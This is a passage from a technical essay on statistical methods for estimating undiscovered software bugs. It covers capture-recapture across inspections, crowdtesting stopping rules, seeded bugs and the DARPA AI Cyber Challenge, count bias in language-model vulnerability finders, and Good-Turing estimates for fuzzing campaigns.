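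Counting affected components instead of individual bugs avoids most of the matching problem. If two testers report trouble in the same component, that counts as a match, even if nobody can tell whether they saw the same bug. A maintainer with several AI bug lists could count affected files in the same way. But a file counts once whether it has one bug or twenty, so the result gives little information about the number of bugs.

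### Two inspections of the same requirements

In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) tested the models on requirements documents that students had written for a capstone course and that later guided the implementation. The defects were the students' own mistakes. The estimates were too low after the first inspection and too high after the second, which Walia and Carver counted as an improvement. Contrary to an earlier result, models that allowed for differences in both how easy defects are to find and how well inspectors find them were not significantly better than models that allowed for only one of these.

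The estimates may have gone from too low to too high because of the benchmark. An estimate of the total is almost never below the number of defects already found. If researchers treat everything found by the end of the second inspection as the true total, an estimate made at that point will almost never be too low.

An overestimate could also come from repairs made between inspections. In the usual procedure, reviewers read alone, meet to collect the defects they found, and hand the list to the document's author, who corrects them. If a second team reads the corrected version and someone pools the two teams' lists as though both had read the same text, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

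A hypothetical document shows how large this effect can be. It has 100 defects, half with a detectability of 0.6 and half with 0.2. Four equally skilled inspectors read it, and then four more do. The table gives the average estimates from two estimators, with and without repairs between the rounds.

| | After four inspectors | After eight, no repairs | After eight, repairs in between |
|---|---|---|---|
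| Different defects found | 78 | 92 | 92 |
| Maximum likelihood (Mt) | 85 | 93 | 104 |
| First-order jackknife (Mh) | 99 | 107 | 124 |
| True total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With repairs, the maximum likelihood estimate goes from 15% too low to 4% too high, the same reversal that Walia and Carver saw. But the jackknife also exceeds the true total when nobody repairs anything, because its estimate is the number of defects found plus most of the number found only once. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reversal whether anyone corrected the documents between inspections. Instructions can have the same effect as repairs. If the second team is given the first team's list and told to report only new defects, the lists cannot overlap even though the text is unchanged.

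The same mistake is easy to make with AI scans. If a maintainer runs several models in the spring, fixes what they find, runs newer models in the autumn and then pools all the lists, they will get the kind of result shown in the last column of the table.

Keeping the rounds separate avoids this error. In the example, about 22 defects remain after the repairs. The second group of four inspectors finds 13 of them, and the overlap among their lists gives an estimate of about 20 defects in the corrected document. Adding the 78 already repaired gives 98, close to the true total of 100. The method requires at least two finders in every round, and it still underestimates if some of the remaining defects are harder to find than others. It also assumes that the repairs introduced no new defects.

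The counts of 78 and 13 still can't show which team was better.

### Deciding when to stop paying testers

In crowdtesting, a company posts an app on a platform and pays members of the public to try it and report problems. Wang's group obtained the records of all 218 tasks that one of China's largest platforms completed in May and June 2017. The records contain 46,434 reports, and an average task drew 213 reports describing 26 different bugs. Someone had already marked each report as valid or not and as new or duplicate, so Wang's group didn't have to work out which reports described the same bug.

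Managers usually closed a task after a fixed time or number of testers, such as five days or 400 people. They said they had little idea how many bugs remained. Most reports late in a typical task were duplicates, and the platform usually paid the same amount for each report.

Wang and colleagues built their batch method into a tool, iSENSE. After each batch of reports, it estimates the total number of bugs with the sample coverage estimator, which allows for differences among bugs and among testers. The table shows the median relative error at several points in a task and the standard deviation of the errors across tasks.

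| Share of the task's reports received | iSENSE, median error | iSENSE, standard deviation | Jackknife, median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −29% | 42 points | −33% |
| 20% | −17% | 40 points | −11% |
| 30% | −8% | 35 points | −6% |
| 50% | −4% | 19 points | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 13 points | +8% |
| 100% | 0% | 4 points | 0% |

These errors look much smaller than those in the staged inspections, but the "true" total here is the number of bugs that testers had reported when the task closed. An estimator that repeated the current count would also reach zero error by the end. Halfway through a typical task, testers had already found roughly 90% of the bugs they would ever report, so the current count would have been about 10% too low. The tool reduced that error to 4%. The jackknife's error of +8% may not be an overestimate, since the apps could well have had bugs that no tester reported.

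The paper also compares iSENSE with a naive guess that every task has the median number of bugs for the 218 tasks. It reports a median error of −26% for this guess, which cannot be right for the guess as described. Half the tasks have more bugs than the median and half have fewer, so the median error should be about zero. The spread of the errors is a better basis for comparison. The guess's errors had a standard deviation of 48 points, against 19 for iSENSE at the halfway mark, so the overlap did add information about individual tasks. At the 10% mark, when stopping would save the most money, the standard deviation for iSENSE was 42 points, so the overlap had added very little.

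Another paper on the same tasks, *Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), tested eight rules for closing a task. The simplest closes a task after a set number of reports in a row with no new bug, and the best number was between 18 and 21. Five others use capture-recapture and close a task when the number of bugs found equals the estimated total. The table compares medians for these six rules and for two settings of iSENSE, which closes a task when the number of bugs found reaches a chosen share of the estimated total.

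| Stopping rule | Bugs found before closing | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 reports in a row with no new bug | 91% | 49% |
| Two-list formula, newest batch against all earlier ones | 93% | 48% |
| Sample coverage (Mth) | 92% | 41% |
| Chao (Mh) | 90% | 41% |
| Jackknife (Mh) | 96% | 7% |
| Chao (Mt) | 50% | 67% |
| iSENSE, set to 85% of the estimated total | 90% | 51% |
| iSENSE, set to 100% of the estimated total | 100% | 30% |

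Wang and colleagues concluded that the simplest rule was slightly better than the two-list formula and recommended trying the simple rule first for this problem. The iSENSE paper does not include that rule in its comparisons, but the rule and iSENSE at 85% perform almost equally well.

The similarity between the first two rows is no accident. Let n1 be the number of different bugs in all earlier batches, n2 the number in the newest batch and m the number in both. The estimated total is n1 × n2 / m, and the number found is n1 + n2 − m. If m is above zero, the two are equal only when

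(n1 − m) × (n2 − m) = 0.

In practice this means n2 = m, so every bug in the newest batch was already known. The best batch size was eight reports, so the two-list rule closes the task when a batch of eight contains known bugs but no new ones. This amounts to waiting for new bugs to stop arriving. Neither rule depends on the estimate being accurate when many bugs remain.

The jackknife rule saves almost no work because its basic formula adds nearly one bug to the estimated total for every bug that has appeared in only one batch. The estimate can equal the number found only when almost every bug has appeared in at least two batches, and by then the task is nearly over. Chao's estimator for Mh adds much less if many bugs have appeared in exactly two batches, so work can stop earlier.

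All eight rules failed on the same kind of task, in which at least 20 reports in a row contained no new bugs and then many new bugs appeared. This happened in 19 of the 218 tasks. Crowdtesters can join at any time, so a lull may only mean that the current testers have found all the bugs they can. A tester with a different phone might then find more, as might an AI model with different strengths after repeated runs of an older one. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the estimate against a prediction based on the software's size, which a lull in the reports would not affect.

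They calculate that the simple rule would save the platform 1.47 million yuan a year, or about $245,000, on 1,000 tasks costing 3,000 yuan each. This leaves out the cost of the missed bugs. Closing early saves 1,470 yuan per task but misses about 2.3 bugs (9% of 26), so it saves money overall only if the average missed bug costs less than about 630 yuan, or $105. A misplaced button in a phone app may cost less than that, but an exploitable vulnerability could easily cost far more.

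### Whether a poor estimate can support a good decision

Managers need an estimate mainly to decide when to stop. In *Using capture-recapture models to make objective post-inspection decisions*, Walia and Carver (2013) start from the premise that an inspection can reveal defects but cannot show that none are left. In their 2008 study, they had concluded that the estimates were useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again, even though the estimated totals were too low after one round and too high after two.

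As in the simulated inspections, the decision depends only on which side of a limit the estimate falls. In the hypothetical document, the maximum likelihood estimate after four inspectors is 85, which implies that about 7 defects remain when there are really 22. A project that tolerates at most 5 remaining defects would correctly order another inspection, while one that tolerates 10 would wrongly stop. After the second round, the pooled estimate of 104 implies that 12 defects remain when there are really 8. If the project with a limit of 10 had held the second round anyway, it would then order a third inspection it did not need.

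A maintainer who knows that an estimated total is probably too low has a good reason to keep looking if it already implies too many remaining bugs, but only a weak reason to stop if it implies few. When Wang and colleagues set the two-list rule to close crowdtesting tasks at 80% of the estimated total, testers had reported a median of only 65% of the bugs. The 80% setting of iSENSE was safer and closed tasks at 89%, partly because it closes a task only after its estimate has stayed the same for two batches in a row.

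The most accurate estimator also did not make the best stopping rule. Wang and colleagues preferred sample coverage because its errors were small and stable. But in the other paper's simpler stopping test, it saved 41% of the cost, while the two-list formula saved 48% and found about the same share of bugs. Waiting for a stable estimate probably helped iSENSE as much as the choice of estimator did.

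A useful estimate should also lead to better decisions than a rule that needs no estimate. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, decisions based on Chapman's correction usually beat never reinspecting, but always reinspecting was right more often in most settings. In crowdtesting, counting reports since the last new bug did as well as capture-recapture. Estimates far from the true total can support reasonable decisions, but in both cases a manager could have done about as well without one. The overlap between lists is more useful when a team has only one round of lists and no sequence of reports to track, as with the two documents that the historical average would have misjudged.

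## Planted defects as a measure of thoroughness

A maintainer with only one finder can create a second list for comparison by seeding the code with known bugs. If the finder cannot distinguish these from native bugs, which were already in the code, the share of planted bugs it catches estimates its recall on the native ones.

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting defects in 1972, according to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, works out the statistics and credits Mills's internal memoranda. It also describes M. Hyman's proposal to give a program to two debuggers and compare their lists, which is the two-list method Bell Labs used on design reviews about fifteen years later.

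### From planted bugs to a total

Suppose someone plants S bugs, and the finder returns s of them along with n native bugs. If it finds the same share of both kinds, then n / N = s / S, where N is the number of native bugs, and therefore

N = n × S / s.

A finder that detects 40 of 50 planted bugs has a recall of 80% on them. If it also finds 30 native bugs, and its recall on those is the same, the estimated total is 37.5 native bugs, so 7 or 8 remain unfound.

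Small counts make this estimate unstable too. In an example from the 1977 report, a program contains 80 native errors and 20 planted ones, and a debugger finds 25 errors in all. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate of native errors is exactly 80. If 6 are planted, it drops to 63, and if 4 are planted, it rises to 105. Planting more bugs makes the estimate more stable. With 40 found out of 50, a 95% interval for recall on planted bugs runs from about 67% to 89%, which gives a native total between 34 and 45, ignoring chance variation in the number of native bugs found.

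A much larger error arises when planted bugs are easier to find than native ones, and planting more bugs doesn't reduce it. If the finder detects 80% of planted bugs but only 40% of native ones, then 30 native finds imply a true total of 75. The estimate is still 37.5, so the maintainer expects 7 or 8 remaining bugs when there are 45.

In general, let p be the finder's average detectability for native bugs and q its average for planted ones. It finds N × p native bugs and S × q planted bugs on average, so the formula gives about

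estimate = N × p / q.

The estimate is off by a factor equal to the ratio of native to planted detectability. This ratio cannot be calculated from a single seeded scan, because the native detection rate p depends on the unknown number of native defects, N. Yip and colleagues therefore had to assume a value for the ratio.

The finder's average catch rate has to be the same for planted and native bugs, which is a weaker condition than the two-list formula requires. In the earlier program with 50 easy and 50 hard bugs, finder A catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If someone plants 10 easy and 10 hard bugs, A finds on average 9 of the 20 planted bugs and 45 native ones, so the estimate is 45 × 20 / 9 = 100, which is correct. If all 20 planted bugs are easy, A finds 16 and the estimate falls to 56. If all 20 are hard, A finds 2 and the estimate rises to 450. The estimate therefore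 depends on how well the person planting the bugs guesses the mix of easy and hard bugs that nobody has found yet.

### Comparing finders on the same planted bugs

Comparing finders doesn't require an estimate of the total number of bugs. Each finder gets a fresh copy of the code with every planted bug in place, and its recall on the planted bugs is s / S. Suppose finder B searches for the same 10 easy and 10 hard planted bugs as A, with a 0.95 chance of finding each easy bug and a 0.4 chance of finding each hard one. B finds 13.5 of the 20 on average and A finds 9, so the ratio is the correct 1.5, even if the maintainer fixes native bugs between the scans.

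Fixes between scans do distort the estimate of the total. After the maintainer fixes A's 45 finds, 55 native bugs remain, 45 of them hard to find. B finds 27.5 of the 55, and dividing by its planted recall of 67.5% gives an estimate of 41. The estimate is too low because the planted bugs resemble the code's original bugs, while the fixes have removed most of the easy ones. Any well-tested project has the same problem, because years of testing have left it with the bugs that are hard to find.

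A ranking on planted bugs carries over to native bugs if the ratio p / q is the same for both finders, but it may not otherwise. Suppose a program has 75 native bugs and 50 planted ones. One finder catches 40 planted and 30 native bugs, and another catches 30 planted and 36 native. Ranking by planted bugs puts the first finder ahead, although the second finds more native bugs.

Running two finders on the same seeded snapshot provides a partial check. In this example, the first finder's results give an estimate of 37.5 native bugs and the second's give 60. Both searched the same code, so if the gap is larger than chance would explain, the ratio p / q must differ between them. If the estimates agree, the ranking of the finders is probably sound, though both estimates could be wrong by the same factor. Confirmed native finds already rank finders that scan the same frozen snapshot, so the planted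 bugs are mainly useful later, when a new finder has to scan code that the maintainer has since repaired.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the largest test of AI finders on planted bugs, the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzers, which feed altered inputs to a program until it crashes. In the 2024 semifinal, nearly 40 systems searched identical copies of five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx (DARPA, 2024). Seven teams went on to the 2025 final.

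| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 59 | 63 |
| Planted bugs found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Real bugs also found, by DARPA's count | 1 | 18 |

The semifinal total comes from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the organisers' slides presented by Carney. The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA miscounted the bugs it had planted in the final, first announcing 70 and later correcting the number to 63. The correction alone raised the share found from 77% to 86%.

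Some of the rise from 37% to 86% surely reflects progress in the technology, as DARPA says, but the two rounds used different bugs under different conditions. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the organisers' data. In the final, teams ran their systems on their own cloud machines instead of in a tightly restricted sandbox, and each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, which contained 30 of the 63 planted bugs, the systems received a specific code change to examine. Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the final's planted bugs, three times for up to six hours. It found 34 (54%), so the final's bugs may have been easier than the semifinal's.

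The 86% is also the pooled recall of seven teams. Individual teams found far fewer bugs, as their scores show. A team earned at most two points for proving that a bug existed, and fewer if it was slow, so the number of bugs it found is at least half its discovery score.

| Team | Discovery points | Fewest bugs that could earn them | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 40 | 1 |
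| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 36 | 6 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 30 | 3 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 28 | 4 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 27 | 2 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 24 | 5 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 1 | 7 |

These minimums are probably close to the real counts. Trail of Bits (2025) reported finding 28 vulnerabilities, and All You Need Is Fuzzing Brain's *Our Key Achievements in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* also gives 28. The minimums total 186 finds. The teams found at most 79 different bugs, including real ones, so on average at least 2.4 teams found each bug. A team's final placing is a poor guide to how well it finds bugs because patches earned more points. 42-b3yond-6ug was second at finding bugs but came sixth, after a fault in its system for submitting patches.

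Breakdowns also distort the comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that the Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped producing output after the third and fourth of the seven phases, and that Lacrosse's system crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs for a single bug. A system may therefore have missed a bug because it had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues consider the Java results more meaningful, because the organisers released nearly all the Java bugs early. Theori led there with 31.6 points to Team Atlanta's 27.0, but Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for every challenge from one of the Java projects. Reliability may matter as much as skill to a buyer, but an estimate of p or q needs to separate the two.

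The final also allows a test of the two-list formula against a known total. The teams together found 54 planted bugs by DARPA's count, and Zhang and colleagues count 22 of these that the fuzzer missed, so the two lists share 32. With the fuzzer's 34 bugs, the formula estimates a total of 34 × 54 / 32, or about 57. The lists contain 56 different bugs, so a maintainer would expect one more, but seven were missing from both lists. The odds ratio between the fuzzer and the teams is 5.1, where independence would make it 1. Nearly all the teams ran their own fuzzers, so it is unsurprising that they and the fuzzer found many of the same bugs easy.

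AIxCC's planted bugs will be less useful for ranking future models because anyone can now get the challenges from its *Open Source Archive*, and developers may include them in training data.

### Whether planted bugs resemble real ones

Zhang and colleagues count 25 real bugs found in the final, more than DARPA's 18. Applying the seeding formula to their figure gives 25 × 63 / 54, or about 29 real bugs in total. That would leave only four undiscovered in 24 code repositories, including the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. We don't believe the total is that low, because many of the projects had already been through OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. Their remaining bugs had been missed by the kind of search that found 34 of the 63 planted ones in a few hours. If real bugs were a tenth as likely to be found as planted ones, the total would be about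 290.

The organisers had reasons to plant bugs that were easier than real ones. They wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities so that language models could not recall the originals. A small number were real, unreported bugs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers made most of the bugs in Wireshark and two other projects easy for a fuzzer to find, to test patching and the handling of duplicates. A few planted bugs were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest. All five in the shadowsocks-libev project were the same mistake repeated in one function, so they provide much less information about a finder's recall than five unrelated bugs would.

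The real and planted bugs also differed in type. Four of the ten real bugs that the teams found in C projects were signed integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for its variable. Only two of the 40 planted C bugs involved an integer overflow. A standard memory-error detector could not detect one of those two, and only Trail of Bits found it.

The number of real finds is uncertain. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports a third count, in which engineers reproduced 27 real issues after the competition. Some were not security bugs under the projects' own rules. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI tell users to expect any type of exception when the software processes documents, so such a crash is not a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the issues. Planting provides an answer key for s but not for n, so the native finds need the same confirmation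 and matching rules as any other bug list.

Planted bugs can also be harder than real ones. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) compared the two kinds directly, though it tested patching rather than finding. Each of 14 language models received vulnerable Java functions, with one request to fix each function. The functions covered 15 real vulnerabilities and 41 artificial ones. A language model made the artificial ones by altering code to undo a published fix, for example by checking the wrong variable. The study used only the altered versions that failed the same tests in the same way as the original vulnerability, which were about 4% of the total.

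At least one model fixed 8 of the 15 real vulnerabilities (53%), but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). Among the vulnerabilities that at least one model fixed, an average of about nine models fixed each real one, compared with about four for each artificial one. If finding works like patching, two models' lists of bugs would overlap less on planted bugs than on real ones, so testing with planted bugs would make the models look more complementary than they are.

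Part of the gap comes from near-copies. Seventeen of the artificial vulnerabilities were variants of two real ones, and no model fixed any of the seventeen. The models fixed 10 of the other 24, or 42%. Memorisation may also contribute to the gap, since the real vulnerabilities and their fixes had been public for years and the models may have seen them in training. If so, the result is weak evidence about undiscovered bugs, which no model can have memorised.

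Automatic planting also tends to cover a narrow range of bugs. LAVA-M, a set of test programs that Garg and Degiovanni mention, contains synthetic memory errors in C code. A finder's score on LAVA-M would not measure how well it detects missing permission checks. Planting several types of bugs and reporting recall for each would at least show where the ranking of finders changes from one type to another.

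### When several bugs share a file

The number of planted bugs in each file can also distort the results. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) took long files of code from GitHub and had a language model insert one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities into each. They asked five models to list every type of vulnerability in each file, choosing from a standard list of 25. The table shows recall for two of the models.

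| Model and language | 1 bug per file | 3 bugs | 5 bugs | 9 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, C | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, JavaScript | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini, JavaScript | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Python | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Pushkar and colleagues call this drop in recall count bias and describe the models as giving up after a few finds. But the model inserting the bugs may have failed to insert all nine, which would also lower measured recall, and Pushkar and colleagues describe no test that the inserted bugs worked. The models also made almost no false reports in nearly every setting. That is surprisingly good for a choice among 25 types, so we are cautious about the scoring.

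*MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues), a later version of the study, calls count bias universal, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier Python results. It also warns that at some densities the files had too little variety in bug types, which made the models look better than they were. This might explain why recall in Python rose.

If count bias is real, it cancels out of the seeding estimate when planted and native bugs share the same files. Suppose ten C files contain eight native bugs each and someone plants one more in each file. At nine bugs per file, Llama's recall would be about 0.46 for both kinds. On average, it would find 37 of the 80 native bugs and 4.6 of the 10 planted ones, which gives an estimate of 80 native bugs. Llama may still miss a few native bugs it would otherwise have found, because planting raises the number of bugs per file.

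The bias does not cancel if the two kinds of bug are in different files. Suppose 90 files have one native bug each, and someone puts 90 planted bugs into ten other files, nine to a file. Llama would find about 85 of the native bugs but only 42 of the planted ones, so the formula would give 85 × 90 / 42, or about 182, twice the true number. If the two arrangements were swapped, the estimate would be about half the true number.

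Rankings can also change with bug density. In the JavaScript files, GPT-4o mini did slightly better than Llama when each file had one bug, and much worse when each had nine. An evaluator who packs many bugs into a few files to save work could choose the wrong finder for a project whose real bugs are far apart. Fixing bugs between scans also lowers the density. If that raises the next finder's recall, that finder will find more of the remaining bugs than the removal estimate assumes, which will make the estimate higher.

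Crowding can also hide bugs from fuzzers. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, the organisers planted six bugs behind a single entry point in the PDF library PDFBox. Four made the program hang and two exhausted its memory. Zhang and colleagues found that one of the hangs kept stopping the search before it could reach two of the others. The hangs also produced nearly identical crash reports, so the systems had trouble telling them apart.

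The five models in the count-bias tests date from 2024 and mid-2025, so current finders may behave differently. An evaluator can check a new finder by planting the same tested bugs in two copies of a program, with one bug per file in the first copy and nine per file in the second. If recall is about the same in both copies, the evaluator can ignore the spacing of planted bugs for that finder.

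## Fuzzing and the chance that the next test finds a new bug

Testers can estimate what a fuzzer has missed without planted bugs or a second finder, because the fuzzer tests the same program so many times. It usually makes its inputs by randomly changing a few valid ones, called seeds, and a tool checks each run for memory errors. In *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), the fuzzer AFL tested the image library libjpeg-turbo with 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours, whereas the NASA inspections had at most eight readers.

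Böhme treats a fuzzing campaign as an ecologist's survey of species. Each input is a captured animal, and what the program does with that input determines its species. The species can be the bug the input triggered, but bugs are rare, so Böhme mostly uses the path the input took through the code.

### The Good-Turing estimate

This framework can estimate how likely the next input is to reveal something new, rather than how many bugs remain. The usual estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on German naval Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

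Suppose a fuzzer has run n inputs. The last one showed something new if no earlier input belonged to the same species. If the fuzzer draws every input in the same way, their order is arbitrary, and any of the n could equally well have come last. The ones that would have been new in last place are those whose species appears exactly once. There are f1 of these, so

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f1 / n.

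Strictly, this is the chance for the last input, not the next one, but after millions of inputs the difference is negligible.

For example, 200 inputs might produce seven behaviours, seen 120, 50, 20, 6, 2, 1 and 1 times. Two behaviours appear only once, so the chance that the next input produces an eighth behaviour is about 2/200, or 1%. The fuzzer should therefore need about 100 more inputs to find one.

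In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, 447 paths had appeared exactly once after 12 hours, which implies a new path every 142,000 inputs, or about every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the expected wait for a new path had grown to 15 minutes. The time since the last new path, which AFL displays, had instead fallen from almost 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second. Böhme found that estimates based on this time could change ten-thousandfold within seconds. The crowdtesting rule of stopping after about 20 reports with no new bug relies on the same kind of signal.

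AFL found no crashes in libjpeg-turbo, but any input that crashed it would have to take a path AFL had not yet seen. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. This bound applies only to a single input. AFL was running about 1,400 inputs a second, and at that speed a one-in-a-million event happens about every 12 minutes.

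### Why the total is harder to estimate

Suppose one program has 100 undiscovered bugs, each triggered by one input in 10 billion, and another has 10,000, each triggered by one input in a trillion. In both programs, the chance that the next input triggers a bug is 1 in 100 million. A campaign of 100 million inputs would find about one bug in either program and would almost never trigger it twice, so the results could not show which program had a hundred times more bugs. In a third program with a single undiscovered bug, triggered by one input in a million, the next input is a hundred times more likely to trigger an undiscovered bug than in either of the first two.

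The total number of bugs counts every bug equally, including those too rare for any fuzzing campaign to find. The chance that the next test finds a new bug depends on how easily the fuzzer triggers each undiscovered bug, so the rarest bugs barely affect this chance unless there are a great many of them.

Böhme also used Chao's lower bound to estimate the total number of paths. For libjpeg-turbo, the estimate was about 6,400 after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate.

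A larger test ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. Some estimates settled quickly. For a JSON parser, the fuzzer had found an estimated 98.7% of all paths after six hours, and it found only 53 more by the end. The XML library libxml2 was much harder, as these averages show. The last column is the number of paths found divided by the estimated share of all paths.

| Hours of fuzzing | Paths found in libxml2 | Estimated share of all paths | Implied total |
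|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,071 | 57% | 8,850 |
| 48 | 6,672 | 67% | 9,900 |
| 100 | 7,656 | 66% | 11,600 |

Böhme ran these campaigns for 800 hours in all, and they found 10,846 paths on average, more than the total implied by the estimates at 48 hours. Those estimates had still correctly indicated that the search was far from finished.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the accuracy of such totals on synthetic programs whose reachable code is known. For real programs, it suggests grouping the same inputs into larger or smaller batches, which should not change a sound estimate.

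Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, say that estimated totals tend to be too low, and plan experiments to find out why. They will also test a proposed rule that the estimated total can be trusted when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The rule has been proved only for species that are all equally common. It would fail if there were thousands of extremely rare bugs, because they would add almost nothing to either count.

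### Fuzzers that build on what they find

The Good-Turing derivation assumes that the fuzzer draws every input in the same way. A blackbox fuzzer does, because it keeps altering its original seeds. The more popular greybox fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and use it as a seed. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that the chance of hitting a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign. The resulting error is called adaptive bias.

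Suppose a program rejects every file that lacks a particular four-byte identifier, and a greybox fuzzer first produces that identifier on its 100 millionth input. The fuzzer saves that input as a seed, and one in every thousand altered copies might now reach new code. But the Good-Turing formula divides the number of paths seen exactly once by the total number of inputs, and the earlier inputs had almost no chance of passing the identifier check. If ten paths have been seen once, the estimate is one in 10 million, which is 10,000 times too low if the fuzzer now works mainly from the new seed.

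Böhme recognised this problem in 2018 but thought that it faded as discoveries slowed. The evidence for the discovery estimate was that ten campaigns on the same program gave figures within a factor of ten of one another, but consistent figures can all be too low. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that such estimates substantially understate the risk. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

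They proposed two corrections. The Reset estimator counts only species that have appeared once since the fuzzer last saved a new seed. The Mean Local estimator makes an estimate for each seed and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that seed. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues instead shuffle the order of inputs within stretches of a campaign, so that each stretch resembles blackbox fuzzing, and then extend the trend. Their error in predicting future discovery rates was at least ten times smaller than an existing method's on four of five programs.

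A second error makes the estimate too high rather than too low. If the species are blocks of code instead of whole paths, one input can reveal hundreds of them at once. The formula then estimates the number of new blocks per input, which can be far higher than the chance of finding any. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th input enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one block seen only once. That count rises from 2 to 3, which gives an estimate of 3%.

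The test of this method used blackbox fuzzing on eight programs, with 20 campaigns on each. The table shows when the chance of reaching new code actually fell to 1 in 10,000, and when each method's estimate fell to that level.

| Program | True time | Good-Turing | Lee and Böhme's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 5.5 hours | Not within 24 hours | 5.8 hours |
| FreeType | 1.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
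| libxml2 | 7.4 hours | 11.2 hours | 7.8 hours |

These are among the method's best results. It was only slightly better than Good-Turing for the image library libpng, and both estimates were badly wrong for the network library libpcap.

Fuzzers also reach new code much more often than they find new bugs. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, the new method's average error was 38 to 348 times the true chance of finding another bug, and Good-Turing's was 124 to 3,557 times that chance. Either method's estimate may serve as a cautious upper limit, but neither is accurate enough to forecast when the next bug will appear.

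The chance that the next test finds a new bug is still harder to estimate for greybox fuzzing. Lee and Böhme found that the Reset estimator was at least 100 times too low on all eight programs. Mean Local was typically about 70 times too high, and about 33 times too high with their method of counting. We would choose Mean Local of the two, because a maintainer who relies on an underestimate may stop while bugs are still easy to find, which is worse than wasting computing time on an overestimate.

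### Users and hidden bugs

The meaning of the estimate depends on who or what supplies the inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to people trying a test version of a program. If n is the number of encounters and s is the number of defects that exactly one person encountered, s / n estimates the chance that the next user encounters a defect that testing missed. They argue that this chance matters more for a release than the number of defects, since ten bugs in an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

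The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one simulation, a program has 20 equally common bugs and 25 users report the ones they encounter. The average estimate is 29.3% and the average true chance is 27.7%, but the estimate is at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. A developer who wants a dependable limit has to add a margin for random variation. The tests used only synthetic data. Public bug trackers would not work because people usually file a defect once, however many users it affects.

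A bug can also hide other bugs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare such a bug to a closed door. If a program crashes whenever someone opens a saved project, nobody can reach the bugs in the project editor. The two authors argue that the estimate already covers the hidden bugs, because these cannot affect more users than the bug hiding them.

The estimate holds for the version people tested, but not for the repaired one. Suppose that out of 100 reports, 30 describe the same crash, 68 describe other defects that several people met, and 2 describe defects that only one person met. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new defect is 2%. If the crash stops the program just before a second bug, fixing it exposes that bug to the same 30% of users, none of whom could have reported it before. The paper describes its estimate as a snapshot to recompute as reports arrive,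 and a maintainer should start a new count after any repair that makes much new code reachable. A finder that reads source code may find the second bug before the crash is fixed, whereas one that has to run the program can't.

### What carries over to AI finders

AI systems also adapt as they work. One that finds a missing length check in one parser may look for the same mistake in the others, so its successive steps are not independent samples. The natural sampling unit is therefore a whole run that starts from the same snapshot with no memory of earlier runs. Restarting may also help the search. Schiller (2026) found that periodically restarting a greybox fuzzer improved its bug discovery, because the way it chooses which inputs to keep can crowd out useful ones.

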